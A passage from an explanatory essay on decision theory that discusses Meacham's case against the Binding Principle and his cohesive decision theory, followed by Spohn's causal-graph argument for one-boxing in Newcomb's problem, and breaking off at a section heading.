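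- An alcoholic likes the atmosphere in a bar but expects to drink if she goes. Going and not drinking would be the best strategy for her, but she should stay at home, because she wouldn't carry it out.

In these cases, the agent expects to lose information, change her values or fail to do what the rule requires. That doesn't cast doubt on the rule. So Meacham considers only agents who expect none of these things.

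When agents cannot bind themselves, both EDT and CDT sometimes lead them to follow a strategy that the theory itself ranks below another. With transparent boxes, EDT ranks always taking one box above the strategy its followers carry out. In Satan's Apple, CDT ranks taking a hundred pieces and stopping above taking them all, which is what its followers do. Agents who can bind themselves avoid both failures, because followers of EDT will commit to taking one box before they look, and followers of CDT will commit to taking a finite number of pieces. A believer in the Binding Principle can therefore blame both failures on the inability to bind.

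### Dithering between Damascus and Aleppo

The last problem that the principle would excuse affects only CDT and comes from a story told by Gibbard and Harper. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

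Suppose that the man knows how Death works. Death's appointment book contains a very reliable prediction, made weeks in advance, of where the man will be, and he dies only if the book is right. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and suppose that the man thinks the book is 99% reliable. If he decides to go to Aleppo, he becomes 99% confident that Death will be there. CDT then values Aleppo at 0.01 and Damascus at 0.99. If he changes his mind, the values swap. Whatever he decides, the other city immediately looks better, which is known as decision instability. EDT avoids this because it values each city at 0.01 and so ranks them equally.

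Gibbard and Harper thought this was the right result for such a strange situation. Any reason the man has for thinking he will go to one city is a reason to prefer the other. Arntzenius considers instability a problem for CDT, because a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decision as soon as she makes it. Joyce disagrees in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, where he defends CDT in related cases in which agents know they will regret their choices. He thinks CDT seems to go wrong there only when people apply it too early, before the agent has taken in all the available information about what its acts would cause.

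The man in the original story at least ends up in one of the two cities. Meacham is more troubled by a version that Reed Richter suggested in 1986, in which the man has to walk. He starts halfway between the cities, an hour from each, tired, hungry and thirsty, with five hours left before nightfall. If he is still outside at dark, Death's jackals will eat him, which is a much worse way to die. As he walks towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that he will end up there and that Death is waiting, so he turns back. The same happens on the way to Damascus, and he turns round again. He stops dithering only when he has just enough time to reach the nearer city, after four unnecessary hours in the desert.

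The man can predict that he will turn back, so one might doubt that his confidence would rise as he walks. Meacham therefore adds some chance, after every step, that the man will involuntarily take more steps in a random direction. Being closer to Aleppo then makes it more likely that he will end up there.

If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and commit to walking there. He would still probably die the next day, but he wouldn't spend the afternoon changing his mind. So this problem too arises only for agents who can't bind themselves, and the Binding Principle would excuse CDT for it.

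### Changing the problem

Meacham thinks this makes the Binding Principle attractive to anyone who wants to keep standard decision theory, but he also thinks the principle is false. His argument starts from an older response to decision instability, which appeals to randomized acts, where a chance event such as a coin toss determines what one does. If the man tosses a fair coin to choose his city, and Death can't predict how it will land, he has a 50% chance of surviving and no reason to wish he had decided differently.

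Most people don't have a suitable randomizing device whenever they need one. A defender of CDT could say that the theory applies only to agents who do, but then it would give no guidance to anyone else. Or he could adopt a principle like the one about binding, that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't randomize. Meacham finds this implausible. Being able to randomize would be useful, but so would knowing everything, and nobody thinks a decision theory may give absurd advice to people who aren't omniscient.

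His main objection is that adding randomized acts creates a different decision problem. It gives the man infinitely many options instead of two, and it raises his chance of survival from almost zero to one half by assuming that Death, otherwise an excellent predictor, can't predict a coin toss. CDT's performance in this new problem is therefore irrelevant to whether it does badly in the original one.

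Meacham makes the same objection to the Binding Principle. Eve has two options each time Satan offers her a piece, but she would have infinitely many if she could bind herself. So saying that she would have been fine if she could have bound herself is just saying that she would have been fine in a different situation. That is true, but the disaster in her actual situation is no less of a problem for the theory that led her to it.

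Arntzenius can't easily resist this. In *No Regrets*, he prefers to understand a decision to randomize as having certain credences about one's own acts at the end of deliberation. He rejects the view that it is a decision to use a chance device, partly because having such a device would put the agent in a different decision situation. If a new device changes the decision situation, it is hard to see why a new power to commit oneself doesn't.

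The two cases differ in a way that makes things worse for the Binding Principle. Randomizing gives the man a chance of survival that he couldn't get by simply choosing a city, whereas binding gives Eve no outcome she couldn't already reach, since by definition each binding act leads to the result of a series of ordinary choices. Without binding herself, Eve could still take a hundred pieces and refuse the rest. Only the reasoning that CDT endorses at each step stops her, so it is hard to blame her doing badly entirely on a lack of options.

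The example of the advisors in their cubicles gives CDT a better defense, because it sticks to agents who can't bind themselves. If it is right for each advisor to recommend his piece, then perhaps Eve's disaster isn't counterintuitive and needs no excuse. How far this helps depends on how closely Eve resembles the advisors. They are strangers choosing simultaneously, while she is one person who remembers what she has already taken. Arntzenius and colleagues would say that this difference doesn't matter as long as her choices don't influence one another, but someone who believes in resolute choice would say that it is decisive.

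Schwarz instead suggests treating the ability to bind oneself as part of ideal rationality. He is "somewhat sympathetic" to this idea, and Meacham's comparison of this ability to the ability to randomize doesn't worry him, because he has argued elsewhere that ideal agents need to be able to randomize. On this view, Eve's disaster shows only that she falls short of the ideal. Schwarz attributes the view to Arntzenius and colleagues, but they wrote that lacking the ability to bind oneself is not "a deficiency in rationality". They hold that a perfectly rational agent can lack it and suffer for it.

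Schwarz's proposal avoids the charge of changing the problem, since it is a claim about which agents the theory describes. But it has the drawback that Meacham pointed out for randomizing. People who can't bind themselves still have to decide what to do, and a theory for ideal agents gives them no guidance. Binding and randomizing also don't solve every problem of this kind. Binding doesn't help a follower of CDT if the prediction was made before she was born. Schwarz's *Absentmindedness and persistent instability* describes a version of the absentminded driver puzzle in which, on one interpretation, the decision remains unstable even if the agent can randomize.

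Meacham suspects that the Binding Principle seems plausible because people confuse it with a weaker claim, which he accepts. The weaker claim is that if no decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, it would be unfair to hold that result against any particular rule. This is a version of the idea that "ought" implies "can". It would excuse CDT and EDT if every possible rule led Eve to disaster, but some don't. On the theories of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen, she should stop if she had planned to. Meacham's own rule is that she should do what she would have bound herself to do, which allows her to stop even if she had made no plan.

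## Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Meacham devised cohesive decision theory to show that not every decision rule leads Eve to disaster when she can't bind herself. One counterexample was enough, so he spends only about a page on the theory in the main text of his 2010 paper. Most of the discussion is in footnote 34, where he says the theory is also interesting in its own right. He called it "committal" decision theory in a May 2009 draft.

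A follower of the theory does what she would have bound herself at the outset to do, without needing an earlier plan, foresight or special willpower. Unlike an agent who has actually bound herself, she still works out what to do at each choice and could do something else.

### Ranking strategies instead of acts

The first version of the theory ranks comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an available act to every decision problem, by their "cohesive expected utility":

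CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w)

CS is the proposition that the agent acts in accordance with a particular strategy, ic is her initial credences, and iu is her initial utilities. The sum works the same way as the one for an act's expected utility. The agent then performs the act that the highest-ranked strategy assigns to her present decision problem.

The colon can be read evidentially or causally, as in standard decision theory. On the evidential reading, a strategy gets credit for anything good that following it would indicate, while on the causal reading it gets credit only for its effects.

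Unlike standard decision theory, the formula evaluates strategies instead of acts and uses initial credences and utilities instead of current ones. It needs both changes. Suppose an agent can see a million dollars in the first of two transparent boxes. If she ranked strategies by her current credences, she would be certain of the million under every strategy, so taking both boxes would still be worth $1,000 more. If she evaluated single acts by her initial credences, she would ignore everything she had learned. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) also concludes, in a different formal framework, that to act as she would ideally have precommitted to act, an agent has to choose a decision rule instead of a single decision and stop conditioning on what she has observed.

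The theory still lets people act on their evidence, because a decision problem includes the agent's current credences, so a strategy can assign different acts to different states of belief. For example, suppose a woman's initial credence in rain is 20%. There is a 20% chance that the forecast will predict rain, in which case the chance of rain is 80%; otherwise it is 5%. Carrying an umbrella lowers her utility by 1, and getting wet lowers it by 4.

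- Never carry the umbrella: 0.2 × (−4) = −0.8
- Always carry it: −1
- Carry it only if the forecast predicts rain: 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.05 × (−4) = −0.36

The last strategy is best, so when she hears a forecast of rain, cohesive decision theory tells her to take the umbrella. Standard decision theory gives the same advice, because the forecast doesn't depend on whether she would carry an umbrella. If the agent's values stay the same and she updates correctly on her evidence, the two theories disagree only when what she would do in one situation bears on whether she gets into it, or on how things go in another. An example is the predictor's decision whether to fill the box, which depends on whether the agent would leave $1,000 behind.

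### One box in plain view

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, let the predictor be right 99% of the time, and suppose that the agent's initial credences reflect this. Under the evidential form, the strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Take one box, whatever it holds | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 |
| Take both boxes, whatever the first one holds | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000 |
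| Take one box if it is full and both if it is empty | $1,000 |

The last figure is low because Meacham's predictor leaves the box empty for agents who would make either prediction come true. The best strategy is therefore to take only that box, whatever it holds. An agent following it who sees the million takes it and leaves the $1,000. In the 1% of cases where the predictor is wrong, the agent sees an empty box, takes it, and gets nothing.

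That last piece of advice depends on the predictor's stinginess. *Functional Decision Theory* uses a simpler rule, under which the predictor fills the box for an agent who follows the third strategy. That strategy is then worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010, the figure that *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* gives for an agent who precommits in this way. This is $10 more than the first strategy is worth, so cohesive decision theory would tell an agent who sees an empty box to take both.

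### How much apple may Eve take?

Satan's Apple has no predictor, so the causal and evidential forms agree. Taking the first n pieces and stopping is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and taking every piece is worth −9.

When no option is best but there is an upper limit on how good the options get, Meacham lets an agent choose any option that falls short of the limit by no more than some tiny amount. Here no strategy is best, and the limit is 1. If the allowed amount is a thousandth, Eve may stop after ten pieces, which falls short by 1/1,024, but not after nine, which falls short by 1/512.

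The theory permits Eve to stop but doesn't require it. Stopping after ten pieces is good enough, and so is stopping after twenty or a million. When Satan offers the eleventh piece, Eve would refuse it under some acceptable strategies and take it under others, and the same is true of every later piece. The theory permits her to take each piece because some acceptable strategy includes taking it. She could therefore take them all and lose Eden, even though no acceptable strategy has her do that.

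Meacham notes that the theories of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen are stricter here, because they require Eve to stop if she had planned or committed herself to stopping. His own theory is enough for his argument because, unlike standard decision theory, it doesn't require her to take every piece. But it is disappointing that a theory inspired by binding still allows choices that get her expelled. One could add a requirement that she stick to a single acceptable strategy throughout, but she would then have to remember which one she had picked, and what she ought to do would depend on her past choices, as it does in the older theories.

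The theory does better with the man who dithers in the desert between Damascus and Aleppo, because his initial credences don't change as he walks. Whatever those credences imply about where Death is, walking straight to a city is better than reaching the same city four hours later.

### What if her values change?

The first version of the theory uses credences and utilities that the agent may no longer have or even remember. Meacham therefore gives a second version:

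CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) · u(wⱼ)

To evaluate a strategy, the agent calculates its expected utility under each set of initial credences, icᵢ, that she might have had, using her current utilities, u. She then averages the results, weighting each by her current credence that she had those initial credences. Suppose she is 70% confident that she had initial credences under which a strategy is worth 10, and 30% confident that she had ones under which it is worth 4. The strategy's value is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2.

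This version has the same standard form as CDT and EDT, because its advice depends only on the agent's current credences, current utilities and available acts. Meacham claims that his rules are self-recommending, meaning that they rank their own followers' strategies among the best. He defined this property for rules of the standard form, so he warns that the claim should be applied carefully to the first version.

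The two versions can have very different implications for someone whose values change. The woman invited to the party, for example, wants in the morning to leave at eleven, but by then would rather stay until three. If her morning utilities are her initial ones, the first version implies that she should go and leave at eleven, as a resolute chooser would. Under the second version she should also go, because going and leaving at eleven is the best strategy by her morning utilities. But at eleven her new utilities apply, so she should stay until three. She ends up with the outcome she ranked last that morning, whereas a sophisticated follower of standard decision theory would have stayed at home.

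The first version has the opposite problem. It requires the person in Meacham's example who comes to care only about money to keep promoting happiness for the rest of her life. The same rule would require a reformed miser to keep hoarding, so it is flawed even though its result in her case may seem admirable.

### Coordinating different people

Meacham suggests thinking of cohesive decision theory as a way to coordinate what one person does at different times. He then proposes a third version that coordinates different people. A global comprehensive strategy, or GCS, assigns a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent, and its value is

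GCoEU(GCS) = Σᵢ cr(oupᵢ) Σⱼ oupᵢ(wⱼ : GCS) · u(wⱼ)

Here oup stands for an objective ur-prior, the one set of credences anybody ought to have without any evidence, assuming there is only one. Using it avoids the question of whose initial credences to use. The agent averages over what she thinks this ur-prior might be, finds the best global strategy, and performs the act it assigns to her.

The global version gives a different verdict in the case of the infinitely many advisors in their cubicles. Each advisor makes only one choice, so under the first two versions advisor 5,000 should still tell Eve to take his piece of the apple. Under the global version, he can consider patterns of advice for the whole group, and in some of the acceptable patterns he tells her to refuse. But nothing ensures that the advisors will all choose the same pattern, so they could still get her expelled.

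The advisors want the same thing, but the global version doesn't make selfish people cooperate, because the formula uses the deciding agent's utilities. In Gauthier's example, a person does best by cheating someone who cooperates, so each person's best global strategy has her cheat while the other cooperates. Both therefore cheat and get 1 each instead of 2.

### Which credences count as initial?

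An agent's initial credences could be the first ones she ever had. Meacham is uncomfortable with this because it seems arbitrary for her decisions to depend on her first credences instead of, say, her last. He prefers to use ur-priors, the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence at all. Objective Bayesians think these are the same for everyone, while subjective Bayesians think they can differ from one person to another. Dennis Whitcomb suggested a third possibility to him, the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

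The theory's recommendation can depend on whether an agent's "initial credences" are her literal first credences or her ur-priors. If the theory uses literal first credences, the agent who starts life knowing what is in the transparent boxes is certain of the contents whichever strategy she evaluates, so she takes both boxes. Her ur-priors leave this knowledge out, so if the theory uses them, its evidential form tells her to take one box.

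Some agents may not have had any first credences. Meacham's later paper on how beliefs should respond to evidence, *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, gives the example of an immortal who has always existed. The paper also distinguishes several possible meanings of "ur-prior". One is any function that, when combined with the agent's evidence at each moment, yields her credences at that moment. Several functions may fit her equally well if they differ only about possibilities to which she has always given no credence.

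This is harmless for a theory of belief, because all these functions agree about what she should believe, but it is a serious problem for cohesive decision theory. Whether someone should take one box depends on how likely her ur-prior makes it that the first box is empty if she is the sort of person who would take both. If she has always known that the first box is full, her actual credences have always ruled that possibility out, so they don't determine how likely her ur-prior makes it.

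For belief, Meacham ultimately favors a different account, on which ur-priors represent the agent's evidential standards and must meet further requirements of rationality. Evidential standards are views about which evidence supports which claims, and they can cover possibilities that the agent has always ruled out. This account therefore seems to suit his decision theory better as well.

### "Why obey my old credences?"

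Several people made a natural complaint to Meacham, asking why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences instead of her current ones.

Meacham replies that it is difficult to turn this into a good objection. If a "reasonable" act is one that maximizes expected utility in the standard way, the complaint assumes that standard decision theory is correct. If it is one that cohesive decision theory recommends, the agent is already doing what is reasonable by her current credences, because they help determine which decision problem she faces. Perhaps the complaint is instead a request for a reason to believe the theory. He answers that we are justified in believing it to the extent that its verdicts are intuitively correct, and that in several cases they are arguably better than those of standard decision theory.

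This answers the simplest form of the complaint, and on the ur-prior reading the credences aren't old, since they describe how the agent ought to interpret her evidence today. But a critic can restate the complaint without assuming anything about expected utility. An agent who sees a million dollars in the first box knows that it isn't empty. Under the theory, she should still leave $1,000 behind, because people who would take both boxes usually find the first one empty. The critic can fairly ask why that should affect her choice when she knows it hasn't happened to her.

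Meacham could only answer this complaint by appealing again to the theory's verdicts in general. That is a legitimate way to defend a theory, but the critic can appeal to verdicts too, and the policy of leaving $1,000 in plain view looked crazy to Gibbard and Harper. So Meacham's reply shows that the complaint doesn't refute the theory, but it gives people who share their intuition no reason to change their minds.

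### The alcoholic at the bar

Meacham admits that his rules also have counterintuitive results. One of his two examples is that the evidential forms recommend taking one box when the agent can see inside both.

The other is the alcoholic who expects to drink if she goes to the bar. Suppose an evening at the bar without drinking is worth 3 to her, staying at home 2, and drinking −10. She thinks there is a 90% chance she will drink if she goes. Going then has an expected utility of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.7, so under standard decision theory she should stay at home.

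Cohesive decision theory recommends that she go. It evaluates each strategy on the supposition that she will follow it, and the strategy of going and not drinking is worth 3. Once she is there, the theory will recommend not drinking, but she doesn't expect to follow that recommendation. Meacham is right that nobody needs willpower to apply his theory, but in this case its advice is good only for someone with the willpower not to drink.

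The result follows directly from the idea of doing what one would have bound oneself to do. If the alcoholic could bind herself, she would commit to going to the bar and not drinking. Since she can't, what she would commit to is a poor guide to what she should do. Meacham had made a similar point against the Binding Principle.

A defender could amend the theory so that the agent chooses only among strategies she expects to carry out. The alcoholic would then stay at home, and Eve could still stop after ten pieces if she trusted herself to do so. But an agent who fully expected to take both transparent boxes would no longer have to consider taking one, so her lack of resolve would excuse her.

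### Do its followers get rich?

Meacham concludes that his rules escape the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. The evidential form does escape it in both versions of Newcomb's problem. Following a one-boxing strategy is evidence that the million is in the box, no matter when the predictor made her forecast, so followers of the evidential form take one box and average $990,000.

The causal form is less successful. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, no strategy the agent follows can influence it. The dominance argument for taking both boxes then applies to strategies as well as to acts, so followers of the causal form take both and average $11,000. Meacham used this case against CDT, but he doesn't mention that it applies equally to the causal form of his own theory.

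One could defend the causal form by rejecting the case. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, proposes to test decision theories much as scientists test medicines, by comparing how well their users do in thought experiments. If the forecast came before the agent's birth, her decision theory can't have influenced it, so Greene thinks the case doesn't test the theory. Meacham can't easily use this defense without giving up his argument against CDT.

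Greene also finds a problem for the causal form when the prediction comes during the agent's lifetime. Suppose the predictor makes her forecast at noon on July 1, 2017. If it is earlier than that and the agent can still influence the forecast, the better strategy is to take one box; otherwise it is to take both. But someone reasoning from ur-priors has no evidence, so she doesn't know what time it is.

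Let p be her ur-prior credence that the forecast is still in the future. If the predictor is practically perfect, the one-boxing strategy gains $999,000 when this is true and loses $1,000 when it isn't. The causal form recommends it if

999,000p > 1,000(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 0.001. Greene thinks that credences like p are vague or impossible to specify. Even if they weren't, the theory's advice would change with details that don't seem to matter. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, for example, p would have to be above 0.1, although one-boxers would still end up with ten times as much as two-boxers.

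The literal reading of "initial credences" avoids this difficulty. The agent's life began before the prediction, so a strategy that she followed from the start could have influenced it, and under the causal form she should take one box. But Meacham considered this reading arbitrary.

Defenders who drop the causal form are left with the evidential form, which Greene thinks gives bad advice in medical cases. In one case, Susan would enjoy smoking. She believes that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but that a certain condition tends to cause both. It seems clear that she should smoke, but the evidential form may tell her to abstain if following a strategy of not smoking is evidence that she doesn't have the condition. Greene acknowledges a possible defense of EDT, that Susan's desires already tell her what she could learn from her choice. Cohesive decision theory can adapt this defense, because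 strategies can take an agent's desires into account. If the condition leads to smoking only by making people want to smoke, then people with and without it are equally likely to follow the strategy "smoke if you want to", so following it is no evidence of cancer.

The evidential form also depends on what kinds of predictors the agent initially expects to meet. Schwarz imagines a demon who offers the usual two boxes but puts the million in the opaque one only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone should take both boxes from this demon. Those who would take one box in the original problem get $1,000, and those who would take both get $1,001,000.

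Suppose an agent initially thinks she is equally likely to meet Newcomb's predictor or this demon, and that neither ever makes a mistake. The strategy of taking one box in Newcomb's problem is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = $500,500, while the strategy of taking both is worth 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,001,000 = $501,000. So even under the evidential form of cohesive decision theory, she should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

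Meacham could reply that a follower of cohesive decision theory has nothing to be embarrassed about, because at the start she expected her strategy to make her richer overall. But if she then knowingly faces Newcomb's predictor, she, like a follower of CDT, takes both boxes even though she expects one-boxers to leave with a million.

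## Spohn's argument that causal decision theorists should take one box

Agents who follow Meacham's theory take one box because they rank whole strategies by their initial credences. Spohn keeps the ordinary rule of CDT, which evaluates a single act by the agent's current credences, but changes the agent's causal model. In his model, the decision to take one box helps put the million there, although the act of taking it does not.

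Spohn had been a two-boxer since 1976, when he developed his own version of CDT in his dissertation. He presented his argument for one-boxing at a conference in April 2003 and published it the same year in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), which is mainly about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The fullest statement of the argument is Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), published in *Synthese*.

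By then, Lewis's reply to "why ain'cha rich?" sounded "self-pitying" to Spohn. A repeated version of the problem had strengthened his doubts. Suppose an agent faces the boxes once a day for 100 days. On the last day, a follower of CDT will take both boxes, and the predictor will foresee this whatever happened earlier. So the agent has nothing to gain by taking only one box on day 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. The agent ends up with $100,000 instead of $100 million. Spohn found this absurd, and since the reasoning starts from a single choice on the last day, he looked for the mistake there.

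### The toxin puzzle

Spohn thinks the argument is easiest to see in a different case, from Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). An eccentric billionaire shows a woman a toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in her account by then, and she is free to change her mind.

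She would happily accept a day of illness for a million dollars, so she would drink the toxin if the billionaire were paying her to drink it. But she can foresee that by tomorrow afternoon, drinking it will bring her only pain. If she plans to change her mind after midnight, she doesn't now intend to drink it, and the scanner will detect this. She could bind herself, for example by hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink, but Kavka's contract forbids such arrangements, as well as hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts.

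Kavka concluded that people can't intend whatever they like. An intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act itself, and the woman has no reason to drink. She has excellent reasons to intend to drink, but they are the wrong kind, much as a bribe is the wrong kind of reason to believe that the earth is flat.

Spohn disagrees, and thinks she can rationally form the intention and then drink the toxin. In his version, the prize is $10,000 and the illness lasts a few hours. His argument depends on separating the act of drinking from the decision that causes it. Decision theorists often use "decision node" for the point in a diagram where the agent acts, but Spohn uses it for the whole state of belief, desire and intention that leads to the act. Like any other event, this state can have effects of its own.

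The woman might make her decision only when the glass is in front of her. The causal relations are then:

- scan → reward
- decision → drinking → illness

Her decision comes too late to affect the scan. If the illness is as bad for her as losing $1,000, deciding to drink makes her $1,000 worse off whatever the scan showed. But the billionaire asked her to decide before midnight, and if she does, the relations are different:

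- decision → scan → reward
- decision → drinking → illness

Now deciding to drink brings both the reward and the illness, for a total of $9,000, while deciding not to drink brings nothing. The decision causes both the reward and the illness, so a follower of CDT can count them. She decides to drink, and the next day she drinks without deliberating again.

The agent could instead decide before midnight to drink and then decide again at noon. Spohn agrees that people do such things. A woman can sincerely promise to marry someone and two weeks later decide, just as firmly, not to. But his model represents how the situation looks to the agent when she decides. Having decided includes intending not to reopen the question, so an agent who expects to decide again about the same act hasn't yet decided. Each act in the model therefore has exactly one decision as its cause.

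This explains why the woman can't get the money by planning to reconsider, but it doesn't obviously explain why she shouldn't reconsider when noon comes. Spohn raises this objection in an imaginary dialogue, where his opponent points out that she would then be better off not drinking the toxin. He answers that someone who decides at noon does maximize expected utility by not drinking, but that someone who decided the night before maximizes it by drinking. Both apply the same rule but decide at different times, and a person who can choose when to decide does better by deciding early.

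The answer relies on what Spohn calls "commitment power", the ability to stay decided until the time comes to act. He credits much of the idea to McClennen's theory of resolute choice. Some cases require more of this power than others. Resisting the Sirens would have taken a superhuman amount, so Ulysses was right to have himself tied up. Drinking the toxin takes some courage. Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem requires hardly any commitment power, because leaving $1,000 behind doesn't involve overcoming disgust.

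### From the scanner to the predictor

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecasts closely match people's choices. The forecast doesn't cause the choice, because the agent doesn't know the forecast, and the choice can't cause a forecast made before it. By a principle that goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they must have a common cause.

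Ellery Eells used this principle in 1982 to defend taking both boxes. As Spohn describes his account, some unknown factor lies behind both the prediction and the agent's decision:

- hidden factor → prediction → payoff
- hidden factor → decision → act → payoff

Suppose the hidden factor is a trait that half the population has. Of those with the trait, 99% decide to take one box, and of those without it, 99% decide to take both. The predictor tests people for the trait. For an outside observer, taking one box is then strong evidence of the million. But the agent knows its own beliefs, desires and intentions. If it finds that it has decided on both boxes, it can be 99% sure that it lacks the trait, whichever act it imagines performing. The trait influences the act only through the decision, so once the agent knows its decision, the act is no further evidence about the trait. Statisticians say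 that the decision "screens off" the act from the trait. The only remaining difference between the acts is the extra $1,000, so the agent should take both boxes.

Eells defended EDT, and this was how he reached the two-boxers' conclusion without giving up the theory. Defenders of EDT answer Nozick's lethal gene example in a similar way.

Spohn's alternative, which he calls "almost shamefully simple", is that the decision is itself the common cause:

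- decision → prediction → payoff
- decision → act → payoff

Newcomb's problem now has the same structure as the toxin puzzle with an early decision. If deciding to take one box leads the predictor to put a million dollars in the opaque box, CDT favors that decision, and the agent then carries it out.

To see why it should accept this picture instead of Eells's, Spohn suggests, the agent should ask itself how the predictor is so accurate. Her record would be an incredible coincidence if she were just lucky or went by the shape of people's noses. The agent already thinks the best theory of its own behavior is that it is rational and maximizes expected utility, and the predictor presumably uses the same theory. She has watched the agent behave rationally in the past, and she works out what such an agent will decide.

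This makes it plausible that her prediction depends on something about how the agent makes decisions, but doesn't show that it depends on this particular decision. The same observations of the agent's past fit Eells's graph if the hidden factor is a general habit of reasoning that shapes both the prediction and the later decision. In 2003 Spohn accepted that he couldn't insist on his own graph because it was too unclear how the predictor works. He called it a picture the agent "may have", and said that the agent should take one box if it is sure enough that the predictor has understood it correctly. In the 2012 paper he makes the stronger claim, stated in the subtitle, that causal decision theorists should one-box.

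### Three stories about smoking

Spohn uses three stories about smoking to show how his argument differs from EDT. The two may look alike because his argument lets the agent treat its choice as bearing on a prediction that the choice doesn't cause.

In the first case, smoking causes cancer, which is a good reason not to smoke. In the second, which is like Greene's case of Susan, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Spohn agrees with other causal decision theorists that someone with the desire should smoke in this second case, which has the same structure as Eells's version of Newcomb's problem.

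In the third story, smoking is again harmless, but the desire to smoke causes cancer by some other route. Spohn says that a rational person who knows this won't smoke and won't even want to. Abstaining is associated with good health in the second story too, but Spohn treats the third differently because there the agent's own state of mind causes the cancer. So he gives weight to a correlation between an act and something the act doesn't cause only when the decision behind the act causes both. He counts himself as a follower of CDT because all the arrows in his full graph stand for ordinary causes.

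The third story also shows how much Spohn asks of the agent. Suppose someone already wants to smoke, and the desire has done its damage. Abstaining now would deprive her of a pleasure without protecting her from anything, so a standard causal decision theorist would tell her to smoke. Spohn's advice helps her only if she can prevent the desire or get rid of it in time. In a later talk, *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn says that people don't choose their desires as they choose meals from a menu. They can influence their desires, but that usually takes time and effort.

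Intentions are easier to control than desires, so the toxin puzzle is a better parallel to Newcomb's problem. But Spohn's decision nodes contain beliefs and desires as well as intentions. In 2003 he defined having decided on an act as being in a state of mind in which that act is optimal, so choosing to have decided on one box means choosing a state of mind in which taking one box is optimal. A two-boxer will reply that people who want money can't get into such a state by resolving to, because taking the second box always adds $1,000.

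### How an arrow can point from the act to the prediction

Most of the 2012 paper explains what the graphs mean. Their variables concern particular events, such as which boxes this agent takes today. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Arrows therefore run forward in time and never form a loop. A variable's "parents" are the variables with arrows leading into it.

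The causal Markov condition connects such a graph with probabilities. Anyone who knows the values of a variable's parents can learn nothing more about that variable from any other variable, apart from its own effects. In the toxin puzzle with an early decision, for example, a positive scan makes it likely that the woman will drink, but someone who already knows what she decided learns nothing further about this from the scan. Spohn also requires that each set of parents be the smallest for which the condition holds. The probability of a whole course of events is then the probability of each variable's value given its parents, all multiplied together. For Spohn's version of Newcomb's problem, this gives

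p(decision) × p(act | decision) × p(prediction | decision) × p(payoff | act, prediction)

An outside observer would describe the situation this way, but Spohn thinks that an agent choosing what to do needs a different model, one that contains no probabilities for the acts it is considering. The agent can work out that both boxes are worth $1,000 more than one without knowing how likely it is to take both. Once it has decided, it can easily predict what it will do, but it can't use that prediction to make the decision.

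A model without probabilities for an act can't contain the probability of the act given its causes. So no arrows can lead into the act, which Spohn sums up as "acts are exogenous". To turn an observer's graph into an agent's graph, one cuts every arrow leading into an act and drops the matching factors from the product. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the same procedure, known as truncation, to represent someone intervening in a causal system. As a result, whatever an act doesn't influence is probabilistically independent of it. Spohn considers this independence the essence of CDT, and in the ordinary graph of Newcomb's problem it leads to taking both boxes.

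The principle seems to rule out his own conclusion. To avoid this, he starts with a "reflexive" model, which includes the agent's decisions among its variables. He derives the ordinary model, which omits them, by first deleting the decision and then cutting the arrows into the act.

Deleting a variable can create new arrows between those that remain. If A influences C and C influences B, deleting C leaves an arrow from A to B. If C is a common cause of A and B, deleting it leaves an arrow from the earlier of the two to the later, because they are still correlated and the graph no longer includes the common cause that explains why. (There is a third, more complicated case, which doesn't arise here.) So an arrow in a small graph may reflect a deleted common cause rather than the influence of one variable on another.

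On Eells's graph, the agent should take both boxes, as expected. Deleting the decision node leaves an arrow from the hidden factor to the act. Arrows into acts are cut, so no connection remains between the act and the prediction.

In Spohn's graph, the decision is a common cause of the prediction and the act. The prediction comes before the act, so by the usual rule the new arrow would run from the prediction to the act. Cutting would then remove that arrow, and the agent should again take both boxes.

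Spohn therefore changes the rule. When the deleted variable is the agent's present decision, the new arrows always run from the act to the decision's other effects, even if those effects happened earlier. The arrow from the act to the prediction leads out of the act, so it survives the cutting. The reduced model is

- act → prediction → payoff
- act → payoff

The arrow from the act to the prediction, which Spohn calls a "shadow arrow", means only that the two had a common cause. It looks like backward causation, but the full model from which it is derived contains none.

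Suppose that the agent always does what it has decided to do, and that the predictor correctly identifies its decision 99% of the time. An agent that takes one box must have decided to do so, so the probability of the million is 0.99 given that the agent takes one box, and 0.01 given that it takes both. Taking one box is therefore worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, the same figures that EDT gives in the standard problem. With the 95% accuracy that Spohn assumed in 2003, the figures would be $950,000 and $51,000.

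### Is the rule about time justified?

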